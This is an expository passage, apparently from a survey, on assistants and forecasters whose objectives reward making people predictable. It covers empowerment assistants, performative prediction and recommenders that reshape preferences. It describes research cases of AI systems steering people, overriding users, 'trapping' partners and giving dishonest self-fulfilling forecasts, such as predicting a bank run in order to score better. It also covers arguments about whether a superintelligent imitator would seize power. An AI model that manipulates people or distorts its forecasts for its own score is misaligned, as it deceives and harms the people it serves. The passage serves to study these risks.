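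Under maximum occupancy, the result depends on whether β is positive, zero or negative. Suppose again that the assistant's model treats the person's dinner choices as noise. With a positive β, leaving the person alone scores 0.61β and steering scores nothing, so the assistant values a person it cannot predict. It would value them even more if they chose by tossing a coin. With β set to zero, which Kiefer notes is the default in the principle's original experiments, the person's choices add nothing to the score. With a negative β, which makes the objective resemble empowerment, the objective penalizes every choice the assistant can't foresee.

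Expected free energy has the same limitation in a milder form. An assistant could satisfy these objectives by planning varied menus and keeping its own options open, while the person it serves eats whatever it provides.

### Rewarding an assistant for another person's options

A designer can change whose options count by putting the other person's actions into the formula. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) did this for an assistant that doesn't know what the human wants. They added the human's estimated empowerment, times a weight, to the assistant's ordinary reward. They illustrate this with a robot that controls several doors. The person's empowerment depends on how many different places they can reach, so opening a door that is too small for them adds nothing, and neither does opening a second door to the same place.

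They first tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated human and the assistant can move the blocks. They compared it with an assistant that tries to infer the human's goal. With the human trapped in the centre and every square a possible goal, goal inference succeeded in 50% of trials and the empowerment assistant in 100%. The goal-inference assistant sometimes moved a block onto the true goal, and the human then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clue. When there were only two candidate goals, including the true one, goal inference also succeeded every time and was faster, averaging 2.6 steps against the empowerment assistant's 4.8.

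Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult video game about landing a spacecraft, with a copilot that could override their controls. Computing empowerment was too slow, so the researchers rewarded the copilot for a rough substitute, the variance in where the craft ended up across ten random continuations from each position. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot. On average, they rated their control higher with the empowerment copilot, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

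The copilot mostly helped by keeping the craft slow and stable, and players said this gave them less control over the side thrusters. When the weight on empowerment was too high, the copilot overrode players who wanted to land and kept the craft hovering, so it never landed. It did this because a craft can go almost anywhere from a hover but has no options left once it lands.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes a more scalable method and gives a more concrete example of the same conflict. It points out that a family with a child has fewer choices of where to go on holiday, and that nobody wants an assistant to discourage people from having children for this reason. Similarly, a person on a diet may ask the dinner assistant to keep dish B out of the house, but an assistant that valued open options above all would still keep some in the freezer.

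The method in that paper uses effective empowerment, which measures how much the actions a person tends to take influence the future, whereas ordinary empowerment considers everything they could do. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, an assistant trained this way played with simulated partners rather than people. It scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3 in three kitchens, compared with 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3 for an assistant that acted at random. In one kitchen it learned to wait until its partner had put an onion in an empty pot and then add another, even though a different pot was nearly full.

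The choice between the two measures matters a great deal in the dinner example. The hand calculation below treats the person's order as their action and the dinner as its result. It assumes that the kitchen serves what the person orders unless the assistant steers.

| | Person's choice looks random | Assistant already knows the mood, which fixes the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary empowerment, if left alone | 0.69 | 0.69 |
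| Effective empowerment, if left alone | 0.61 | 0 |
| Either measure, if steered to A | 0 | 0 |

Both measures reward the assistant for respecting a choice that its model can't explain, which expected free energy didn't do. The person's order fully determines the dinner, so the order's unpredictability counts as influence instead of ambiguity. However, once the assistant knows the person's mood, effective empowerment gives it no credit for respecting the order, because the person will do only one thing and their action carries no further information about the future. Ordinary empowerment still gives full credit, because the person could have ordered something else.

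Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, use this property of effective empowerment to design a coding assistant. The assistant writes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. To train it, they take programs written by people and cut each one at a random point. A language model then estimates the probability of the code that follows, and the assistant learns to write the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. The method doesn't require people to rate the output or the assistant to infer their goals.

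In a study with 18 programmers, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, they accepted its suggestions 31% more often, and they deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. The assistant leaves decisions to people where they are hardest to predict, whereas the worry about predictability would lead one to expect it to override them there. A dinner assistant designed the same way would order A by itself on relaxed evenings, when its forecast is 95% certain, and ask on tense ones. On one relaxed evening in twenty the person would have wanted B, so it matters a lot how easily they can refuse, as the programmers could. The study's figures measure how well the programmers liked the help, not whether their code became more alike.

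An assistant that protects one person's options can still reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed an assistant, a user and a bystander on a small grid with movable boxes. The assistant learned to help only the user, with one of two objectives. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

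| What the assistant can do | Objective: the user's empowerment | Objective: the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Some of the harm was accidental. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander began in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left them there because moving the box never helped the user.

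The freezing result is closest to the worry about unexplained variety. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated their movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's options, so it had already allowed for the noise and had less reason to remove it. The researchers haven't tested this hypothesis separately. If it is right, an assistant that plans around unpredictable people may leave them more freedom than one that waits for the disturbance to stop.

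Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective increased that empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. Someone also has to decide how much each person's options should count, and Yang and colleagues know of no correct weights. Their bystanders follow fixed rules and never adapt or complain, unlike the other members of a real household.

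### Preferences learned from experience

All these designs need someone to write down the right objective. An agent could instead learn its preferences by counting its observations and coming to prefer the common ones. People may acquire many of their values in a similar way. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) argues that human values are mainly concepts people learn through language, and that these concepts come to guide action partly because people copy socially approved behaviour.

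The danger for the dinner assistant, as for a SMiRL agent, is that it learns from outcomes it has influenced. Suppose it starts with a count of one for each dish, and its model treats the person's choices as noise. Left alone, the person would choose A on seven evenings in ten, but they happen to order B on the first. The assistant's preference for B is now two thirds. On the second evening, its expected surprise is 0.89 nats if it leaves the person alone and 0.41 if it steers them to B, so an assistant that only minimizes this score will steer. After nine evenings of steering, its preference for B has reached 92%, and it continues indefinitely to steer the person to their less favoured dish because of what they ordered on the first evening.

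Counting only the dinners that the person chose freely would break this loop, but the assistant would eventually learn the 70–30 preference, which also led it to steer. Keeping a separate count for each mood would work better. If mood fully determines the choice and the assistant doesn't interfere, after 18 low-mood evenings it will expect B on such evenings with a probability of 19 in 20. It will have learned the matching preference, with its 0.95, in about two months. So experience can teach an agent to value a person's freedom to vary, or the reverse, depending on what it counts and whether it acts before it has learned enough.

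### An agent raised on human conduct

Ratoff (2021) makes the most optimistic argument about learned preferences in *Can the predictive processing model of the mind ameliorate the value-alignment problem?* He argues that an AI built on predictive processing would come to share people's moral motivations, such as valuing humanity as an end and avoiding harm, whatever motivations it began with. Predictive processing is a theory closely related to active inference, in which the mind works by reducing prediction errors. Ratoff gives several reasons to expect any future general AI to have this architecture, including that it might be the easiest to build or the only one that can support general intelligence.

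In Millidge's reconstruction of the reasoning, most of the human behaviour that a predictive agent learns from is moral, or at least involves no attempts to take over the world. An agent that acts in line with this behaviour would therefore act as people ordinarily do, even if it is intelligent enough to see other possibilities.

Millidge largely accepts this. An agent that only made human behaviour as probable as possible would act like an average person, and an average person would be very unlikely to carry out a plan to seize power. But he thinks such an agent would be nearly useless, because the world already has plenty of average people and the reason to build a superintelligence is to do things that people can't. He also expects it to suffer from the dark room problem. He concludes that builders who want useful work will add goals of their own.

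Predictive processing allows an agent to prefer varied outcomes, because it describes how the agent reduces errors without specifying which errors they are. If the agent compares what it senses with what it predicted from human records, it imitates people. If it compares the state of the world with a desired state that someone has written in as a prior, it pursues that goal, good or bad. Millidge points out that engineers already build predictive controllers the second way, and that a prior over world states and a utility function are mathematically interchangeable ways to write a goal.

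This reply is hard to answer because Ratoff's argument faces the dilemma that Klein raised about thirst. If evidence can revise all of the agent's expectations, the human record may well shape its motivations, as Ratoff hopes, but the agent will also give up any useful goal when the evidence contradicts it. If some expectations resist revision, the agent can keep a goal, but the human record can't change that goal. Ratoff's claim that the initial motivations don't matter requires the first kind of agent, but a company selling a product will want the second.

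Millidge's concession about safety may also be too generous. Ordinary people are mostly harmless partly because they have little power. A good model of human conduct would take circumstances into account, and people with great power over others have a worse record than average. A superintelligent imitator might reasonably count itself among them.

An agent trained on records of past behavior might also resist social change. This is an inference from the formula, and no experiment supports it yet. Suppose 95% of the dinners in an agent's record contained meat, and it has learned to prefer that same proportion. A vegetarian dinner then has a surprisal of 3.0 nats, and a dinner with meat has 0.05. An agent that only imitates people would cook meat itself and let others eat what they liked. That could still slow a change in habits if such agents did much of the cooking. An agent whose preference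 covers what other people eat would have a reason to keep them from changing. If half the population gave up meat anyway and the agent updated its record, both dinners would have a surprisal of 0.69 nats and the reason would disappear. But agents that ran enough kitchens could prevent the habit from spreading that far, and their records would continue to show that nearly everyone eats meat.

Moral change could also surprise such an agent. In a society where slavery was normal, abolitionists were an unusual minority, and their success would have been a large prediction error for an agent that had learned what was usual there. But the human record also contains campaigns, arguments and reforms, so an agent with a good enough model of history would expect some customs to change. If it had learned to value humanity as an end, as Ratoff predicts, it might even support the reformers. That would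 depend on whether its preferences were based on people's customs or on the reasons people give for revising them, and a record of behaviour contains far more examples of customs than of those reasons.

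## Predictions that change what they predict

The dinner assistant influences people by shopping and writing menus, but a system can also influence them just by making a forecast. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, and the larger payments make default more likely. Traffic forecasts send drivers onto other roads. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives these examples and calls such predictions performative because they lead to decisions that change the outcome. *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, distinguishes prophecies that become more likely to come true because they were made from those that become less likely.

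A forecaster can gain from this influence without preferring any particular dish or other outcome, as long as it is scored on accuracy and can push people towards behaviour that is easier to forecast.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

Standard machine learning looks for the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss ℓ on data from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model and write it D(θ). This is the data that results once people act on the model's predictions. The performative risk is a model's average loss on the data it brings about:

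PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one brings about. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all models, with each model judged on the data that it brings about itself.

A hand calculation shows how far apart these can be. Suppose a website publishes the probability p that a certain restaurant will be full that evening. People who like a lively place come when the forecast is high, so the restaurant is full with a frequency of

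f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

The site measures its loss by squared error, which is (1 − p)² when the restaurant is full and p² when it isn't. On average this comes to

f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = (p − f)² + f(1 − f)

The term (p − f)² measures how inaccurate the forecast is. The term f(1 − f) is the variance of the event, which is highest when the restaurant is full half the time.

Suppose the site retrains every month by replacing its forecast with the frequency it observed the month before. If it starts at 90%, the next forecasts are 74%, 64% and 59%, and later ones settle at 50%. The restaurant is then full on half of all evenings, so the forecast is accurate and stable.

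| Forecast | How often the restaurant is full | Inaccuracy | Variance | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 32% | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The only accurate forecast has the highest loss of any the site could publish. A site that accounts for its own influence would therefore publish 0% or 100%. Either forecast is wrong by 20 percentage points, but it makes the evenings more predictable, reducing the entropy of the event from 0.69 to 0.50 nats.

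The strength of this effect depends on the score. If the site uses surprisal instead of squared error, it has to avoid forecasts of 0% and 100%, because surprisal is infinite when an event forecast at 0% happens. Its best forecasts are about 17% and 83%. With the lower one, the restaurant is full on about 30% of evenings, and the average surprisal is 0.67 nats, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50%.

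The result changes if people react against the forecast. Suppose diners avoid crowds, so that the frequency is 0.8 − 0.6p. The stable forecast is again 50%, with a loss of 0.25, but now it is also optimal, so the site can't reduce its loss by steering diners. A forecast of 0%, for example, fills the restaurant on 80% of evenings and has a loss of 0.80.

This protection is complete only because the stable forecast is 50%. If the frequency is 0.42 − 0.4p, the stable forecast is 30%, with a loss of 0.210. If the site publishes 34%, it scares a few people away, which lowers the frequency to 28% and the loss to 0.206. A forecaster can therefore gain a little from a false alarm too. In both kinds of case, the gain comes from moving the event's frequency further from 50%.

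The strength of the influence also matters. When the stable forecast is 50%, self-fulfilling steering reduces squared error only if a ten-point change in the forecast moves the frequency by more than five points. With less influence, the stable forecast has the lowest expected error. At other odds, even a weak influence moves the forecast with the lowest expected error away from the stable one. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With one choice of numbers, a ten-point change in the forecast moves the frequency of heads by two points. The stable forecast is then 75% and the optimal forecast is 83%, although heads comes up only 77% of the time when the forecast is 83%.

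### When retraining settles

Retraining doesn't always reach a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues show that it does if the loss is well behaved and people don't react too strongly. They call a distribution ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by some amount shifts the distribution by at most ε times that amount. They measure the shift by how far, on average, one would have to move the probability to turn one distribution into the other. Let β be the smoothness of the loss, which limits how fast its slope can change, and let γ be its strong convexity, which is a minimum for how sharply it curves upwards. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

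ε < γ / β

In the restaurant example with squared error, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.6, so the condition holds. The gap between the forecast and 50% shrinks by two fifths each month.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these assumptions is dropped. In one of their examples, adapted to the restaurant, everybody stays away if the forecast is 50% or more, and everybody comes if it is lower. The retrained forecast alternates between 0% and 100% and is wrong every time. The optimal forecast is 50%, which leaves the restaurant empty every evening. Attendance is then perfectly predictable, even though the published forecast is still 50%.

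Such jumps are common because many decision makers act only when a forecast passes a threshold, as a bank might when it approves every loan above a certain score. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that most earlier work on convergence assumes that small changes in the model have limited effects on the data, an assumption that thresholds violate. The reassuring result about retraining therefore covers fewer real systems than it might seem to.

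Another theorem limits the distance between the optimal model and a stable one to 2Lε/γ, where L measures how strongly the loss depends on the data. But in the restaurant example, the limit is 0.6 and the actual distance is 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two models are sure to be close only when the influence is weak. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, neither stability nor optimality implies the other in general.

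Researchers have developed methods for reaching both. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, lists variants of retraining that seek stable points. It also lists methods such as performative gradient descent, which estimates how the performative risk changes with the model and reduces that risk directly. For a company that cares only about its loss, the direct method looks like an improvement. In the restaurant example, it would start with a forecast just below 50% and lower that forecast to 0%.

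### Training that exploits influence

A forecaster can gain from steering and still never learn to do it. After each evening, ordinary training compares the forecast with what happened and adjusts the forecast to fit better. It treats the outcome as given. The slope of the restaurant site's full loss is

2(p − f) + 0.6(1 − 2p)

but ordinary training follows only the term 2(p − f). If the site forecasts 40%, the restaurant is full on 44% of evenings, so ordinary training raises the forecast towards 50%. The term 0.6(1 − 2p) represents the site's influence on the diners. With that term included, the best adjustment is to lower the forecast.

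AI safety researchers have debated whether this difference would keep a more powerful predictor from influencing events to make its predictions come true. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) imagines a general prediction machine whose makers worry about self-fulfilling prophecies. John Maxwell's reply, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), considers a machine whose model of the world may include something called the Predict-O-Matic without identifying it as itself. Such a machine would struggle to plan how to use its own influence.

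Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, argues that the problem can arise anyway if the machine believes in "superpredictors". A machine that expects the published forecast to come true, whatever it is, could settle on almost any forecast and find it confirmed. These informal arguments about an imaginary machine suggest that a machine without self-knowledge wouldn't steer people deliberately but might still do so by accident, much as the agent on the grid wore a path without planning to.

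Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied this question in experiments with small learning systems. They define auto-induced distributional shift as a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as if it weren't there, and they suspected that changing the training method could reveal it even if the loss stayed the same.

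Their simplest test involves no users. A learner predicts two random numbers, both with a mean of zero, so its best prediction for the current round is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no variance in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error but makes the next round easier. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this.

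Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best-performing fifth. Many populations now made the biased prediction. A learner that had biased its earlier predictions faced an easier task at selection, so it looked more accurate than the others and the method copied it. The effect was stronger in large populations and with frequent selection.

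Another test used a game in which cooperating loses the learner half a point now but earns it a full point in the next round. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximize only its current-round reward, so the intended behaviour was never to cooperate. The basic learners passed without population-based training but often failed with it. A different method, Q-learning, failed in 10 of 30 runs even without selection between learners, though only from a specially chosen starting point. Q-learning estimates an action's value from the average reward that follows it. Because the learner usually repeats its last action, rounds in which it cooperated often included the point it had earned by cooperating the round before, which raised its estimate of cooperation's value.

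The last experiment simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The learner had to predict which article a reader would click. Showing an article increased the reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw came back less often. Over 20 runs, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, and also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. When Krueger and colleagues compared learners at the same accuracy, they found that population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, and less below that. They built the influence on readers into the simulation, so the results are not evidence that real readers respond this way, but they do show that a training method can make more use of an influence that already exists.

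As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any influence it had on one copy would benefit another learner. This "context swapping" worked well in both simple tests, although with ten learners and selection at every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also prevented all the failures in Q-learning. On the simulated news site, it made no noticeable difference to the shift in readers. They think the copies of the site had become so different that each one required different behaviour.

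A company might reproduce the problem without population-based training. Suppose it retrains the restaurant forecaster honestly but tests two versions in separate cities, one that forecasts 50% and one that always forecasts 0%. After a few months, the first has a loss of 0.25 and the second 0.20, so the company keeps the second, which misleads people. Using separate test groups has the opposite effect to context swapping, because each version benefits from its own influence.

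### Scoring rules and honesty

Perhaps a better score could remove the incentive. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters who can't affect the outcome do best by reporting what they believe. Squared error and surprisal are both proper. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the forecast does affect the outcome. They have in mind an "oracle" AI that only answers questions, which some researchers have proposed as a safer design than an AI that acts. They count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once it has made that forecast, so honest forecasts are also the stable ones.

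They prove that no strictly proper scoring rule always gives an honest forecast the best score. For each rule, they construct a pattern of influence in which the only honest forecast scores worse than a dishonest one. This conflict is also typical, because if the pattern of influence is smooth and random, then under mild assumptions no forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is both honest and optimal. The weak-influence restaurant, where 50% was both, is an exception that depends on the odds being exactly even.

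Their example of a bank run has more serious consequences than a full restaurant. A newspaper's AI forecasts the probability p that customers will rush to withdraw their money, and readers react. The probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

There are three honest forecasts, at 10%, 60% and 90%. By a hand calculation from this formula, however, a forecast of 100% has the lowest expected squared error, at 0.054, and leads to a run about 95% of the time. The best forecast that keeps customers calm is about 3%, which leads to a run about 8% of the time and has an expected squared error of 0.078. The AI therefore gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain, even though it has no goal of harming the bank.

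Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes with 1,000 randomly generated patterns of influence, of which 948 finished within the time limit. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 from the true probabilities and 0.15 from the honest forecast, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences across the five outcomes. The error correlated only loosely (0.31) with the strength of the forecaster's influence and depended more on where the honest forecast lay. These are toy models, and nobody knows how closely real influence resembles them.

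For questions with two possible outcomes, some scoring rules keep the forecast that scores best as close to honest as one likes, provided the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But these rules are hard to use, because the closer to honest the forecast has to be, the more unevenly the rule must penalize errors, and the unevenness grows exponentially. A human expert might lose millions of dollars for an error when the probability is near two thirds and only a few cents for the same error when it is near one half. An AI trained this way might be much less accurate near one half.

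With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee this accuracy for every pattern of influence of a given strength. The smallest error that a rule can guarantee shrinks only as the influence shrinks. So the right scoring rule might make a forecast between two dishes accurate, but no rule can guarantee that once there is a third dish, at least without knowing more about how the person reacts.

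The more promising remedies change how the forecaster is trained but not how it is scored. The forecaster improves its forecast while treating the outcome probabilities as fixed, then observes the new outcomes and repeats. Retraining works this way, and so does gradient descent that ignores the effect of the forecast. In the bank example, retraining ends at 10% from any starting forecast below 60%, and at 90% from any above it. The system never compares the two results to see which is easier to predict.

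This removes the preference for predictability but not the harm. A forecast that the bank has a 90% chance of failing is honest and stable, and the bank probably fails. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using such forecasters only where there is one honest forecast and it is desirable. They also acknowledge that a very capable oracle would ideally not think about how to influence the world at all.

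Oesterheld and colleagues also analyse prediction markets and no-regret learning. In a prediction market, traders bet on the outcome and the price serves as the forecast. If each trader has only a small share of the market, nobody gains much by moving the price to change the event, and the price ends up close to an honest forecast. Large traders could still manipulate it. Over time, a no-regret learner does about as well as the best alternative in hindsight. Oesterheld and colleagues judge the alternatives as if the outcome probabilities would have stayed the same, which leads to honest forecasts. Other researchers use a definition that also counts how each alternative would have changed the outcomes, which leads to the performative optimum. A developer who chose "regret minimization" as a safety measure without checking the definition could get a system that steers outcomes to improve its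 own score.

Another proposal is to ask the forecaster what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. It then can't improve its score by changing the outcome, as long as it is scored only on occasions when nobody sees its answer. But the answer may be of little use to people who read it. If the restaurant would be full on 30% of evenings without a forecast, publishing a forecast of 30% would raise the frequency to 38%.

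### How much power a forecaster has

All of this depends on how much a system can influence people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of it. For each person u, let z(u) be that person's data now and z_f(u) what it would be if the firm took action f. The firm's performative power is

P = max over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

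where dist is a measure of distance that the investigator chooses. It could count minutes of video watched, for example, or clicks. Power in this sense is the largest average change that the firm could cause.

Hardt and colleagues distinguish learning, in which a firm fits its model to existing data, from steering, in which it also changes the data. A firm that accounts for its influence when it optimizes can "steer the population towards more predictable behavior". Their example is a video platform that rewards creators for consistency so that it can predict their audiences more easily. They prove that a firm can gain at most 4LP by steering, where P is the firm's power and L again measures how strongly the loss depends on the data. A firm with almost no power therefore gains almost nothing by steering instead of just learning.

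High measured power doesn't show that steering is worthwhile, although low power can rule it out as a worthwhile strategy. If the restaurant site starts from 50% and changes the plans of no more people than it has to, its power is 0.3 and the limit on its gain is 1.2, but its actual gain is 0.05.

Competition can reduce this power. Hardt and colleagues show that in a market with many equally influential firms, the firms' forecasts approach a stable point, while firms that collude choose the optimal point, as a monopoly would. In the restaurant example, two competing sites are enough. If half the diners follow each site, the frequency is 0.2 + 0.3p₁ + 0.3p₂. By a hand calculation, when both sites forecast 50%, the frequency is also 50% and neither site would gain by changing its forecast. No other pair of forecasts has this second property. If the sites cooperated, both would publish 0% or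 both would publish 100%.

This works because both sites forecast the same event. But a household assistant forecasts its own household's behaviour, so a rival assistant next door doesn't reduce its influence there. Competition would help mainly if the person could easily switch assistants. Hardt and colleagues also model people who adapt to get a favourable decision. In that model, a firm's power is limited by how much better its service is than the alternatives, and is highest when the firm can tailor its decisions to each person, as a household assistant would.

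In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this kind of power in online search. Their question came from the European Commission's case against Google, which led to a fine of €2.42 billion in 2017. The Commission found that Google had favoured its own shopping comparison service by moving rivals down its results and showing its own service in a prominent box. To estimate how much such changes affect clicks, the researchers built a browser extension that rearranges search results before the user sees them. More than 80 people used it over five months and made about 57,000 searches during their everyday browsing.

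For each search, the extension picked an arrangement at random. It might leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, or hide the advertisements and shopping boxes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues explain that it never added anything to the page, and that the changes took about 40 milliseconds, too fast for people to notice. Because the arrangement was random, differences in clicks between the groups were due to the position of the results rather than their relevance.

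| Change to the top result on Google | Reduction in its clicks |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | 42% |
| Moved down two places | More than 50% |
| Moved down, with advertisements or shopping boxes also on the page | 66% |

The effect was larger on Bing, but less certain because the participants seldom used it. Position also mattered more for searches with many possible results. If people clicked only according to settled preferences, moving a result would not change how often they clicked it.

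These figures are lower bounds on power over clicks, since the search engines could make many changes that the extension didn't try. Extending them to all users requires assuming that what one person sees doesn't affect what another does, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. The volunteers may also differ from other users, and the experiment measured immediate clicks rather than lasting habits.

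The experiment is strong evidence that a widely used system can change what people choose by reordering the options, as the dinner assistant did when it put dish A at the top of every menu. But it didn't test whether any arrangement made people's clicks easier to predict. Researchers could test this by comparing the entropy of the clicks, as well as their number, under each arrangement.

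## Systems that shift people's preferences and behavior

Moving a search result changes which link people click today, but a system that chooses what someone sees every day for years might also change what they want to click. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote *Human Compatible* (2019), argues that social media already does this and makes people more predictable. In his Reith Lectures, a series of BBC radio talks quoted in the New Statesman (2021), he said that recommendation algorithms learned to change users' minds because a more predictable human "can be fed items they are more likely to click on", although the designers had expected the algorithms to show users more of what they already liked. He added that users with more extreme preferences seemed to be more predictable.

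### Clicks and predictability

Suppose a news site shows one story at a time to a reader who wants politics 70% of the time and sport 30%, with no pattern that the site can find. The site gets the most clicks by always showing politics, and the reader clicks on 70% of the stories. If the reader came to want politics 95% of the time, the same policy would get clicks on 95%.

But a site that earns money from clicks doesn't always gain from predictability. A reader who clicks on 2% of stories is very easy to predict, with an entropy of 0.10 nats per story. Raising the rate to 40% raises the entropy to 0.67. That change earns the site more money, but an agent that only minimized prediction error would prefer the reader who hardly ever clicks. Experiments with click-maximizing recommenders therefore test whether predictability is useful as a means to some other reward. Researchers have to reward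 predictability directly to find out what happens when it is the goal.

In a podcast for the World Economic Forum, Russell said that predictability matters for these algorithms as a means of raising revenue, and that he didn't think the companies had intended to polarize anyone. The algorithm represents a person only as a record of what it showed them and whether they clicked. Training for long-term clicks favours items that make later clicks more likely, even if they do so by changing the person. Russell called the available data suggestive but not conclusive, because the companies keep most of their data private. His claim that algorithms have learned to manipulate people was based on mathematical models.

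Such models can show that an incentive exists, but not how large it is on a real platform. Showing people what they already like may be much easier than changing their tastes. A reader can also become more predictable without a change in taste, for instance by discovering a series they want to finish. This is hard to distinguish from a change in preferences using click records alone.

### Robots that steady their partners

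Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, made a partner's stability part of the goal. Their agent meets the same partner repeatedly and can't see the partner's strategy, which may change between meetings. They give the example of a beach volleyball player whose teammate keeps hesitating over balls that fall between them. The player can step back, so that the teammate learns to take those balls every time. The agent's reward is

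R = (1 − β) R(task) − β d(z_j, z_{j−1})

where z_j is the agent's estimate of the partner's strategy in meeting j, d is a measure of distance, and β sets how much stability counts. In six of the seven tasks, d is 1 if the strategy has changed and 0 if it hasn't.

In most tasks, the agent has to estimate its partner's strategy from what it sees. One neural network takes the record of the last meeting and produces a code for the partner's next strategy. Another uses the code to predict what will happen in the next meeting, including the agent's reward. Training adjusts both networks until the predictions are accurate, so the code comes to represent the aspects of the partner that affect the task.

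| Task | What makes the partner settle |
|---|---|
| Get close to a hidden target on a circle (four versions) | The agent finishes outside the circle |
| Overtake a slow car before a road hazard | The agent moves into the left lane early |
| Reach for a hidden goal on a table with a robot arm | The arm finishes above a certain height |
| Find a goal from a speaker's messages | The agent passes close to the speaker |

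The agent earned about as much task reward as one that could see the partner's true strategy. In the driving task, it was the only agent that learned to avoid all collisions. In the speaker task, it outperformed the agent that could see the strategy, because a speaker who keeps using the same words is easier to understand. An agent rewarded only for stability (β = 1) kept the speaker steady but ignored the goal. SMiRL, the method that rewards familiar states, often failed to keep the partner stable.

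The partners were all programs with fixed rules, and each rule gave the agent a way to make the partner settle. Wang and colleagues describe the robot arm as a stand-in for a robot that serves food and then withdraws to avoid intimidating the person eating. They expect that stabilizing people's strategies would help robots learn faster, but they leave tests with people to future work. The experiments show that an agent can learn to steady a partner that responds in a fixed way. *RILI* (2022) uses simulated partners whose way of responding changes, and also reports a study in which people built towers with a robot.

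The reward doesn't include the partner's interests. Wang and colleagues point out that stabilizing the partner's strategy need not reduce the task reward in the long run if one stable strategy is at least as good for the agent as any other. Both drivers in the overtaking task benefit from a convention about lanes, but the person and the assistant in the dinner example may want different things.

A hand calculation shows how much weight on stability would make the dinner assistant steer. Suppose its task reward is 1 when the person gets the dish they want and 0 otherwise, and the person wants dish A on a random 70% of evenings. If the assistant serves whatever they order, the task reward is always 1, but the dish differs from the previous evening's 42% of the time. If it serves A every evening, the dish never changes and the average task reward is 0.7. Steering gives the higher total only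 when β, the weight on stability, is above about 0.42.

Rewarding stability also differs from rewarding predictability. Someone who eats A and B on alternate evenings is perfectly predictable, but the assistant would receive the full penalty every evening. This reward would push even people with regular habits towards doing the same thing every time, unless the agent's code treated the whole pattern as one strategy.

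An agent can learn to hold a partner still without any reward for stability. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020), an agent was penalized for its distance from a hidden target that moved in response to where the agent ended up. The agent learned to overshoot or undershoot on purpose until the target moved near the agent's starting point, and then to keep it there, which reduced its penalty. The researchers say this policy "traps" the other agent. In settings where all the partner's strategies were equally good for the agent, influencing the partner brought no advantage.

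Wang and colleagues included this earlier method in their comparison. In the speaker task, it found the steadying detour after about 1,250 meetings but then abandoned it because it reduced short-term reward. The agent with the explicit stability reward found the detour after about 250 meetings and kept to it. An agent may fail to learn a useful way of influencing others if the benefits come late, and rewarding stability directly makes this failure less likely.

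### Simulated recommenders

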